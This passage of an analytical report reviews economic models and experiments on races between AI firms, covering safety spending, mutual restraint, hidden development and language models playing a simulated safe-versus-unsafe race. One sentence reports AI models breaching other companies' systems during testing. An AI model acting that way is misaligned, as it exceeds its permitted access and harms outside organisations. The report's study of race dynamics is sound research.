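The rise is steeper when Gan assumes that three labs racing at full speed have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Two labs then put 11% of their computing power into research and face a 53% risk. Four labs put in 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% risk. These figures assume that extra labs add danger only by making everyone hurry. If each lab adds a fixed hazard of its own, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

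So a race between two firms is probably safer than one among five, other things being equal. That is somewhat reassuring while there are only two leaders, but the risk would probably rise if more firms caught up.

### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), and spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely once it does. If the industry's resources are fixed, spreading them over more firms shifts money from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

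They also find a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit when AGI arrives, after allowing for the chance that a rival gets there first and the chance of catastrophe. Above that number, a firm expects to lose, but all the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains why in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

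An example with numbers invented for this report shows how this can happen. Suppose the first firm to succeed safely earns 100, and a disaster costs every firm 100. The chance that the winner causes a disaster equals the share of its budget it spent on speed. A firm that spends its whole budget on speed takes a year on average to finish, and halving that spending doubles the time. Firms discount future profits at 10% a year.

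With two firms in this race, each spends 21% of its budget on speed and expects to gain about 15. With five, each spends 28% and expects to lose 13. A firm that dropped out while the other four carried on would expect to lose 26, because it would give up its chance of the prize and still face its rivals' disasters. If nobody raced, all five would do better because they would lose nothing.

The critical number of firms here is three, so two firms are below it. The number would be lower if firms had more to lose from a disaster relative to the prize, or if the first small cuts to safety added most of the risk. If each firm would lose twice the value of the prize in a disaster, and the risk rises with the square root of the share spent on speed, even two firms race at a loss. Nobody has measured these quantities for real AI firms, and it would be hard to, so no one can say with confidence whether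 a race between OpenAI and Anthropic is above or below the critical number.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that larger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but make it safer below the cutoff and more dangerous above it. In the example, cutting every budget to a tenth raises the risk from 21% to 24% with two firms and lowers it from 28% to 27% with five.

According to UChicago Harris, the researchers explain the favourable case this way: richer firms can afford safety alongside speed. The example suggests why the effect reverses above the cutoff. Speed improves a firm's chance of winning but also ends the race sooner. Below the cutoff, firms look forward to the end, and poorer ones spend extra on speed to reach it sooner. Richer firms will get there soon anyway, so they can move some of that money into safety. Above the cutoff, firms dread the end, and poorer ones hold back on speed partly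 to delay it. When all the firms are rich and the end is near, holding back achieves little, so they stop. A limit on computing power could therefore make two firms below the cutoff less safe, although it would still give everyone else more time to prepare.

### Mergers, promises and a public competitor

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation, commitments to caution and a careful public project can each help in some circumstances. In the example, consolidation would cut spending on speed from 21% to 9%, because a single owner would bear both firms' losses and have no rival to beat. But it would also end price competition and concentrate control over a powerful technology, which the example doesn't account for.

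The researchers argue that a firm that can convincingly commit itself to more safety should lead its rivals to slow down too, and that all of them can gain. Gan's model partly supports this. If one of two evenly matched labs slows down slightly, the other always slows a little in response. With three labs at Gan's baseline figures, though, a small slowdown by one doesn't lead the others to slow down.

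A firm can benefit from promising a little restraint, but if it promised as much as both firms would like to see, most of the benefit would go to its rival. In the example, a firm that commits to spending 20% on speed rather than 21% ends up very slightly better off, because its rival cuts back too. If it commits to 10%, its rival cuts back only to 18%, and the careful firm's expected gain falls from 15 to 12 while its rival's rises to 28.

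A public project would put safety ahead of speed, giving the world a safer way to reach AGI, and the researchers expect it to make private competitors more cautious. I find this less convincing as a general claim. Suppose a public laboratory joins the two-firm race with the same budget as each firm, spends 10% of it on speed, and leaves the firms with nothing if it wins. The overall risk falls only from 21% to 20%, and the firms speed up slightly because they have one more rival. They might well slow down if the laboratory shared its results with them, because they would then lose less if it won.

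The model can also explain why executives warn about AI and build it anyway. A firm that races at a loss would gain from a rule that slowed everyone, so Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may call for such rules out of self-interest as well as concern for the public. They could also want to keep new competitors out, which would be profitable whether or not AI is dangerous.

### When staying out gives no protection

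David Tan takes the fear of a rival's disaster further in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025. With the United States and China in mind, he models two sovereign states that can each deploy AGI or wait. If a deployed system turns out to be safe, the state that deployed it gets most or all of the benefit, but if it turns out to be unsafe, both states suffer the same catastrophe.

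Suppose a safe system is worth 100, the chance that it is safe is 60%, each side would lose 200 in a catastrophe, and deployment costs 10. Deploying first is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 − 10 = −30. Letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.4 × 200 = −80, because the loser of the race gets nothing but still faces the risk of catastrophe. A side that expects its rival to deploy would rather go first, even though it expects a loss from doing so.

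The expected loss from a catastrophe is 80 whether a state goes first or second, so it doesn't affect that choice. Going first is better once the prize exceeds the cost of deployment divided by the chance of safety, or about 17 here. Deployment is worthwhile on its own merits only if the prize exceeds 150. Tan calls the range between these two limits the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe were 400 instead of 200, the lower limit would stay at 17 and the upper one would rise to 283. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which the players deploy at an expected loss, without making them more careful.

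Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so the worse a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. An AI firm that waits can still be ruined by a disaster that a rival's AI causes.

Each side has more reason to hurry if it thinks it is the safer one. Suppose a state believes that its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. Going first then has an extra value of 0.1 × 200 = 20. This value grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the side most worried about disaster may have the strongest reason to hurry. The same reasoning applies easily to firms. Tan's own examples are Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who have each justified taking part in the race by the good his company could do there, though at most one of them can be right that his company is the safest.

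The harm from a disaster cancels out only to the extent that both firms suffer it. A faulty product may badly hurt its maker but not its rival, and may even send customers to the rival. In the example, if the rival suffered half as much as the firm responsible, a firm would prefer to go first only if the prize exceeded 83. If the rival suffered nothing, the prize would have to exceed 150, and the suicide region would disappear. Tan's argument therefore applies to a loss of control or a backlash that shuts down the whole industry, but not to most of what can go wrong with a commercial AI model.

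The assumption that the loser gets nothing also fits firms less well than states. Tan justifies it for states by supposing that AGI would let the winner dominate the loser in every field. By contrast, OpenAI, which came second, took 37% of the two leaders' combined sales in the third quarter of 2026. If the loser kept 37% of the prize in the example, firms would deploy once the prize exceeded about 64, although deployment would make sense on its merits only above 238. The race would start later than if the loser got nothing, but it could still start much too early. With the example's original figures, Tan's formula implies that the loser would have to keep 47% of the prize for the competitors to wait as long as their joint interest required.

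Liability could have the same effect, but the firm that deployed an unsafe system would have to pay twice what the catastrophe cost each player, on top of its own loss. Tan accepts that nobody could put up that much money to cover a global disaster, and suggests smaller sums for accidents that people would survive. Courts and governments can impose such payments on firms far more easily than anyone could on states.

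Tan's most questionable step, for both states and firms, is to take the rival's advance as given. If neither side deploys in the example, both get 0, which is better than −30 or −80, so a side that was sure its rival would wait would wait too. If both deploy at once, with an even chance of being first, each expects −55, which is still better than −80. The example is therefore an assurance game, in which racing is the worse of two equilibria and may be avoidable. By Tan's account, a 2025 report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for RAND, a policy research institute, similarly finds that restraint becomes stable once the expected harm exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the report describes the situation before a race begins, whereas his players are already in one.

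That reply is only partly convincing, because players in a race can still react to each other. *Against racing to AGI (2025)*, which is also mainly about states, argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. A firm that speeds up because it assumes its rival will may therefore help cause the rival to speed up. Tan's players also decide only once, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic release new models every few months and can each see, after a lag, what the other has done.

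## When can two rivals slow down without an outside rule?

A firm that can see what its rival is doing can slow down for as long as the rival does, and speed up again if the rival speeds up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when this is enough to keep two profit-maximising firms at a safe speed without a regulator or an enforceable contract. It can be enough if the risk of disaster is large compared with the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down. Unless the risk is very large, each firm must also find out soon enough what the other is building. Even then, the two may race because each expects the other to.

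### Earlier models of research races

The first models of research races, from around 1980, had each firm choose its investment once. Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole in 1983, and Christopher Harris and John Vickers in 1985 and 1987, let firms watch each other's progress and react to it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) say that work is about preemption, leapfrogging and the discouragement of laggards. If only the winner gets a patent, a firm that falls behind may give up, which lets the leader take its time. But both firms have reason to keep going if the laggard can still jump ahead.

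In AI, a firm in second place still sells its models, so it has little reason to give up and let the leader slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the fear of disaster can lead the rivals to slow down.

### Speed, profit and hazard

A firm's capability in this model is the sum of its past speeds. Five quantities decide what the firms do:

- *g* is the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of a firm's top speed.
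- *α* is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability.
- *β* is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. It is smaller than *α*, so both firms earn more when they advance together.
- *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profit.
- *λ* is the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes while the leading firm is ahead of safety. Otherwise there is no risk.

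If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate *α* − *β*. If both pace, they move at speed *g*, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*), and they run no risk. For two firms that start level with each other and with safety, and face a constant hazard, the values are

pacing = 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

racing = 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

This is the usual way to value a growing income, which is to divide it by the discount rate minus the growth rate. Hazard acts like a higher discount rate because a disaster ends the income.

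Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is 0.5. Pacing is then worth 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.400 for each unit of profit a firm earns at the start, and racing is worth 1 / (2 + *λ*).

| Hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

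The first change comes at a hazard of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is 0.5 here. This is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. The second comes at (1 − *g*)*α*, or 1.0, which is the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing down alone. A firm gives up less when both slow down because its rival's slower progress does it less damage.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that permanent pacing can't be an equilibrium when the hazard is below the first cutoff. Between the two cutoffs, permanent pacing and racing in every situation are both equilibria. Above the second, permanent pacing is still an equilibrium but racing in every situation is not, though the theorem doesn't rule out equilibria there that mix racing with waiting. If the hazard rises as the leader gets further ahead of safety, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing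 the same value.

### When the firms prefer to race

At a hazard of 0.3, each firm expects 0.435 from a race and 0.400 from pacing. Both therefore prefer to race, though the public may not want them to, and would turn down an agreement to slow down even if someone could enforce it. The chance of a disaster is 26% in the first unit of time, and if the firms race forever, a disaster is eventually certain. The firms accept this risk because they discount the future and count only their own profits.

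Suppose two firms discount profits at 10% a year, and their profits would grow by 8% a year if both raced and by 4% if both paced. They would both prefer racing at any hazard below 4% a year. A 4% hazard adds up to a 33% chance of disaster over ten years.

Both firms can be stuck in a race they would rather leave only when the hazard is between the two cutoffs. It has to be high enough that both regret the race, but not so high that one of them would gain by slowing down first. At a hazard of 0.9, for example, racing is still an equilibrium even though it leaves each firm 14% worse off than pacing.

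Some executives talk as if they were in that position. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. This is weak evidence, because an executive who privately preferred to race could have given the same answer, knowing that no such pause was on offer.

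### Why slowing down alone fails

Two level firms that had to choose once between pacing forever and racing forever would face these payoffs at a hazard of 0.9, with A's first:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| A races | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

If B races, pacing doesn't protect A, because the hazard depends on the firm in front. A only falls behind, and gets 0.256 instead of the 0.345 it could have had by racing.

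A firm with a lead can at least reduce the risk for a while by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader is level with safety and its rival is 0.1 units of capability behind. If the leader paces until the rival catches up, nobody is in danger during that time. But this rival races whatever happens, so once it catches up, the leader has lost its advantage and the race resumes. The leader gets 0.340 from slowing down this way and 0.345 from racing throughout. At a hazard of 1.2, the same slowdown would be worth 0.322 and racing 0.313, which is why racing in every situation is no longer the leader's best plan above the second cutoff.

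A firm can benefit from committing to caution, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues recommend, because its rivals respond with restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's racing equilibrium, however, the rival does not plan to respond this way.

The payoffs in the table form a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people too often assume AI fits this game. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether it fits depends on the hazard. If the firms choose only once, they are in a prisoner's dilemma at hazards between 0.5 and 1.0. Below 0.5, racing is better for each firm and for both together. Above 1.0, they are in an assurance game, in which each firm would pace if it were sure its rival would too.

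### How the threat of a race sustains pacing

Firms can escape the dilemma more easily when they can see and respond to each other's moves. Suppose both are pacing at a hazard of 0.9, and each plans to race forever if the other ever stops pacing. A firm that breaks away no longer gets the 0.417 in the table, because its rival starts racing as soon as it notices. It gets 0.345 instead of the 0.400 it would get if both kept pacing. The threat is believable because, once one firm is racing for good, the other gets 0.345 by racing and only 0.256 by pacing.

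Fudenberg and Koh show that, up to the second cutoff, the threat of a race sustains permanent pacing exactly when both firms would rather pace together than race together. If they don't prefer pacing, no other threat can sustain it either. At a hazard of 0.3, for example, both firms want to race, so the threat of a race wouldn't deter either from breaking away.

Models in which firms choose their speed only once, such as Gan's, can't include such a threat. In Gan's model, if one lab cuts its research to the level that would be best for all the labs, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety it would get if every lab made the full cut.

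An endless race is a harsh punishment for what might be a misunderstanding, since real firms judge each other's progress from imperfect tests. But pacing doesn't have to rest on punishment. Under the plan in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. A leader close to the safety line waits for it, unless the lead is worth more than the safety. Once the firms are level, both pace. Neither gains by breaking away, because it would have to keep racing to stay ahead, and that is worth less than pacing.

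This plan requires the laggard to hurry. The further behind the laggard is, the longer the leader has to wait and the more profit the leader gives up, so the leader would be less willing to wait if the laggard also slowed down. A laggard that speeds up while the leader holds back may therefore be following the plan, although the leader could easily mistake this for bad faith.

Two rivals can slow down without an outside rule only if they start close to the safety line. A model that is ahead of safety stays dangerous during a pause, so firms that are far ahead would face a period of risk without any growth. At a hazard of 0.9, two level firms would rather race forever than wait more than 0.12 units of time for safety to catch up. At a hazard of 1.2, the limit is 0.19 units. Even in the region where only pacing survives, firms too far ahead of safety would keep racing.

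Cooperation between the firms can also be unsafe for others. Between the cutoffs, if the discount rate and the hazard sum to less than *α*, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing and waiting. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they run a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid. The firms in the example discount the future too heavily for this equilibrium. At a hazard of 0.9, their discount rate would have to be below 1.1, but it is 3.

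### Firms that can't start again

A firm can retaliate only if it can resume the race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that has stopped can't, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would be too expensive. They also assume that the danger comes from developing AI, not from using existing models, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped.

If two firms can each see immediately when the other stops, both will eventually stop, provided the risk gets high enough compared with the gains from going further. Each knows that its rival will also want to stop once it sees the first firm stop. But they may stop very late. In one illustrative case, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows as the technology advances, and the two firms divide a growing market according to how advanced they are. A firm whose rival had never left the starting point would stop after running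 a 44% risk of disaster, while two evenly matched firms can both keep going until the risk reaches 78%.

If each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, each wants to be the second to stop. The first to stop loses business to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. If the delay is long enough, both firms may keep racing forever. When it is short enough, the race ends in every equilibrium, and the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

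### Hidden models

The threat of a renewed race is also a weaker deterrent when firms can hide what they are building. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the deployment lag is a fixed length, *L*, so a firm that secretly starts racing gets a head start of *L* before its rival reacts.

While its rival is still pacing, the racing firm's profits grow at the rate *α* − *βg*, which is 1.5 in the example. When the rival finds out and races too, growth falls to 1, but the racing firm keeps a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. With a hazard of 0.9, the value of breaking away, counted from the day the first hidden model goes on sale, is

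*B*(*L*) = 0.4167 − 0.0718 × e^(−2.4*L*)

With no lag, breaking away is worth 0.345, less than the 0.400 from pacing. As the lag grows, the value of breaking away rises towards 0.417, the value if the rival never noticed. It passes 0.400 when *L* is about 0.61. At that point the secret racer's lead raises its profits by 36% compared with a rival that had kept level, and no later punishment takes the lead away. With any longer lag, the firms can't sustain pacing.

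The longest workable lag depends heavily on the risk. At a hazard of 0.6, it is only 0.09 units of time. At 1.0 and above, pacing can continue whatever the lag, because a firm wouldn't benefit from racing even if its rival never reacted. Pacing still isn't guaranteed. Fudenberg and Koh show that when models are hidden, joint racing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. At a hazard of 1.2, for example, two firms could both race because each expects the other to be racing in secret, even though both would be better off pacing.

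These lags don't translate reliably into months. If the discount rate of 3 stands for 10% a year, one unit of time is 30 years and the longest lag at a hazard of 0.9 is 18 years. But then the profits of two racing firms would grow by only about 3% a year. If their profits instead grew by 50% a quarter, as AI firms' revenue recently has, one unit would be about seven months and the longest lag four and a half months, but the firms would have to discount the future at an absurdly high rate. The example shows that hidden development can break an agreement, but not how many months of secrecy would be too many.

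Two of the model's assumptions make the lag result harder to apply. The first is that every firm has the same top speed, however capable its AI is. If a hidden AI helps to build its successor, the secret lead grows instead of staying fixed, and the longest workable lag is probably shorter. The second is that hidden AI is harmless until its release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions AI models that breached other companies during testing, so in practice the danger can start earlier. This would make secret racing more dangerous to everyone else, but somewhat less attractive to the firm doing it, since the firm would run the risk before earning anything.

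Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators who work inside the company.

### Other firms

The theorem covers two firms, but the formulas suggest how a third would change the result if each rival reduced a firm's profits as much as the one rival does in the example. Three racing firms would gain nothing from their combined progress, because *α* − 2*β* is zero, so they would prefer to pace together at any hazard above zero. A firm that slowed down alone would still give up growth of 1.0. The range of hazards in which firms can be stuck in a race that none of them wants would therefore grow from 0.5–1.0 to 0–1.0. Pacing would also be possible throughout that range, as long as all three could watch one another. *Racing to Ruin* gives an upper limit, for any number of firms, on how far they race when they see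 each other stop.

A newcomer that doesn't take part is a bigger problem. Amodei put the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If two leaders advanced at half speed and a newcomer that far behind could advance at full speed, it would catch up in one to two years. The leaders' restraint would then no longer limit the danger, and they would be back in the position of a firm that slows down alone. Amodei argues that voluntary measures aren't enough and that only a law can make compliance widespread, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

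### Safety that money can buy

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that safety advances at a fixed speed, however much the firms spend on it. In reality, firms can make at least some progress faster by spending more. Mathur reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects in November 2026.

Faster safety progress makes restraint easier because firms give up less growth by pacing. In Gan's model, a lab that quadruples the share of its computing power devoted to safety learns one and a half times as fast. If the same increase raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.75, the two cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.25 and 0.5. Firms facing a hazard of 0.9 would move from the range where they could be trapped to the one where only pacing is stable. Even firms facing a hazard of 0.3 would now prefer to pace together.

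The value of pacing would also rise from 0.400 to 0.444 for each firm. But both firms would get this benefit no matter which one paid for the research, so each would be tempted to let the other pay. Gan also assumes the relationship between spending and learning rather than measuring it.

Putting more into safety doesn't replace slowing down. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% while the labs keep racing lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. If the labs keep the share at 5% but coordinate on a slower pace, the probability falls to 4%. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion for a hazard that rises gradually from zero. Even if safety advances almost as fast as AI can, racing can remain an equilibrium, because the danger grows so slowly that racing firms have little reason to stop.

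### Losses to the public and disagreement about risk

Firms that care about the public would slow down more readily. Suppose each firm counts the public's loss from a disaster as equal to its own. This has the same effect as doubling the hazard, so a true hazard of 0.3 would count as 0.6. Racing would then be worth 0.385 to each firm and pacing 0.400, so the two could agree to slow down. If they gave the public's loss three times the weight of their own, the hazard would count as 1.2 and pacing would be the only outcome left. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model although no incident forced it to. It may be giving the public's losses some weight, or it may expect its rivals to follow.

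The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard. If A believes it is 0.3 and B believes it is 0.9, A wants to race, and B's threat to race in return doesn't deter it. B then races too, because pacing alone would be worse. The firms don't have to agree exactly, but the more optimistic one must believe the hazard is above the first cutoff. That firm's estimate also sets the limit on secrecy. If A believed the hazard was 0.6 and B believed it was 0.9, A would tolerate a lag of up to 0.09 and B up to 0.61, so the longest workable lag would be 0.09.

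Two firms may both fear a disaster without knowing that the other does. *Racing to Ruin* considers a case where each firm suspects that the other might never stop, whatever the danger. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop immediately or race forever. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help at intermediate levels. It shortens the time that a firm is exposed after stopping first, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and neither firm will stop if both wait.

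## What do experiments and other industries show about rivalry and safety?

In theory, whether two firms can hold back depends largely on how each reacts to the other. Nobody can rerun the race between two AI companies to observe those reactions, so the evidence comes from games played by volunteers and from industries where someone has measured quality.

### People in a two-company race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. Each earned 1 unit if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the safe one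 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

Unsafe choices carried no penalty until the end, when the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If the maximum was 60%, for example, a winner who had played unsafely in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

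The table gives each player's expected earnings in a race of average length (nine rounds) if both stick to one way of developing. The last row shows what people chose from the second round on.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against a safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
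| Unsafe against an unsafe rival | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Share of choices that were unsafe | 64% | 56% | 56% |

At a maximum of 10%, a player does better by being unsafe whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs form an assurance game, in which a player does best by being safe if the rival is also safe, yet people still chose the unsafe option more than half the time.

That was less foolish than it looks, because players could change their minds between rounds. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe round puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. Even at the 90% maximum, one unsafe round in nine carries only a 10% chance of a setback and raises the player's expected payoff from 59 units to about 99. A small lead is therefore worth more in the game than it would be to an AI firm.

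Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Before collecting the data, they had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a separate test of people's appetite for gambles would predict their choices in the race. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% group later, and its members did play less safely than the others. But they recruited that group months after the rest, and 69% of its members were South African, against 23% in the 60% group, so the comparison is weaker than a simultaneous random assignment would have given. (Nationality didn't predict unsafe choices, which makes this less worrying.)

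The clearest other pattern Domingos and Han found was that people tended to be unsafe after their rival had been. In one version of the analysis, a player's odds of being unsafe were about 2.4 times as high in the round after a rival's unsafe choice. For someone who would otherwise have been unsafe half the time, that means being unsafe about 70% of the time. This looks like the retaliation that sustains restraint in theory. However, a further analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, found a weaker link that narrowly missed statistical significance.

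The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players were safe, the player in front was less likely to switch to unsafe development. This result was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and the pattern didn't hold after a player's own unsafe round.

A bigger limitation is that every participant had a rival. Without a group that developed the technology alone, the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less safe. The setback also hit only winners, so coming second protected a player from it. At the 90% maximum, a player who starts safe against an always-unsafe rival and then copies that rival stays half a step behind and expects to earn about 17 units. That is more than double what two players earn by being unsafe from the start. Coming second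 wouldn't protect a player from a shared hazard. People might play more safely if their recklessness could hurt the other player too, or they might see less point in holding back.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people had been unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano (a small OpenAI model), 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

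The models' play also varied much less than people's. Pham and colleagues used a program to sort 760 players' first five rounds into 11 groups with similar sequences of moves. People appeared in every group, but all of Opus 5's races and 93% of Sonnet 5's fell into two groups, both of which began with a round of mutual safety.

Opus 5 played unsafely in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%. If two players each stick to one choice, both do better when they both play unsafely at 10% and safely at 90%. People's behaviour changed far less as the risk rose. However, a model playing against its own copy can expect the other side to reason as it does, which makes mutual restraint easier than it would be for two companies with different managers.

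A short instruction could outweigh all of this. Pham and colleagues told models how much risk the company's executive was willing to take. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' own willingness to take risks, measured before the game, was almost unrelated to how they played.

The models may not always have understood the game, either. Pham and colleagues tested how well a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may be better at this, but they didn't take the full test.

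In Armstrong and colleagues' theory, more competitors usually make a race more dangerous. Two of the language models didn't follow that pattern. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the payoffs changed along with the number of companies.

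Cobben and colleagues tested a wider set of dilemmas in GT-HARMBENCH, first released in February 2026 and since revised. It contains 1,535 short scenarios, including one in which a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. Fifteen models each played both sides of the scenarios, and the researchers counted how often the models chose what was best for the two sides together.

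The models did so in 61% of cases overall, with rates of 77% in the games of chicken, 57% in the stag hunts and 47% in the prisoner's dilemmas. Individual models differed widely. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative option 98% of the time and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 2% of the time. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from these dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish option about 91% of the time on average.

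Cobben and colleagues also added different ways of reaching agreement to the scenarios and tested them on six models. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a choice to each side raised the share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points, from 62%, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In the games of chicken, contracts raised mutual crashes from 6% to 38%, because models that expected the other side to give way often went straight ahead. Exchanging messages raised crashes to 26%. A promise to hold back can therefore be dangerous in a game of chicken unless it binds both sides, at least when the players are language models.

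### From a £2 prize to a boardroom

An experiment with a £2 prize can show that recklessness doesn't require unusual people. Most of Domingos and Han's participants had no strong taste for gambling, but many were reckless once they were competing with a rival for a prize. Such an experiment can also suggest how people react to each other, for instance that they become reckless when their rival does.

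The percentages don't carry over to companies. Participants made each decision within two minutes, couldn't talk to their rival, and stood to lose only money they had just won. A board has months, lawyers and a reputation to protect, all of which should make it more careful. But its directors may answer to investors who have put in billions, and much of the harm from a mistake would fall on people outside the company. It is hard to say whether real executives would act more or less safely than the participants.

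Recruiting experts helps with only part of this problem. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI development, usually with eight to 12 players in small teams. In at least ten sessions, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 more than half were training to do so. Such players know the industry far better than paid volunteers do, but they still didn't have a real company at stake. The organisers also found groups mostly by word of mouth, among people already interested in AI strategy and its risks, who may be more cautious than the typical executive.

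### Scientists who race to publish

Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, race to publish first because whoever does gets most of the credit, which matters to their careers. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the data can resolve. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the archive to test whether competition leads to worse work.

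They first estimated how important each structure looked before anyone had solved it. They used facts known at the start, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often the structure would be cited. They then compared structures near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) with structures near the bottom (the 10th). Those near the top were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists finished these structures more than two months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would put an average structure below about three-quarters of the others.

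Important proteins might have lower-quality structures because they are harder to work on. Hill and Stein tested this by looking at publicly funded groups whose job is to fill gaps in the archive and who care much less about being first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. Quality fell less steeply with a protein's importance in these groups, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the whole drop. Hill and Stein also ran a survey that randomly varied how much competition scientists believed they faced. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

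This is probably the best evidence that racing itself lowers quality. But the 0.7 figure is the whole difference between very promising and unpromising projects, not the effect of adding one rival, and competition explains only some of that difference.

Other teams later recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repair work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The work would have been cheaper if the first team had taken its time, but the damage was reversible. A race to release AI models would also do reversible damage if its only result were faulty products that someone could fix in the next version.

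### Garages that compete to pass dirty cars

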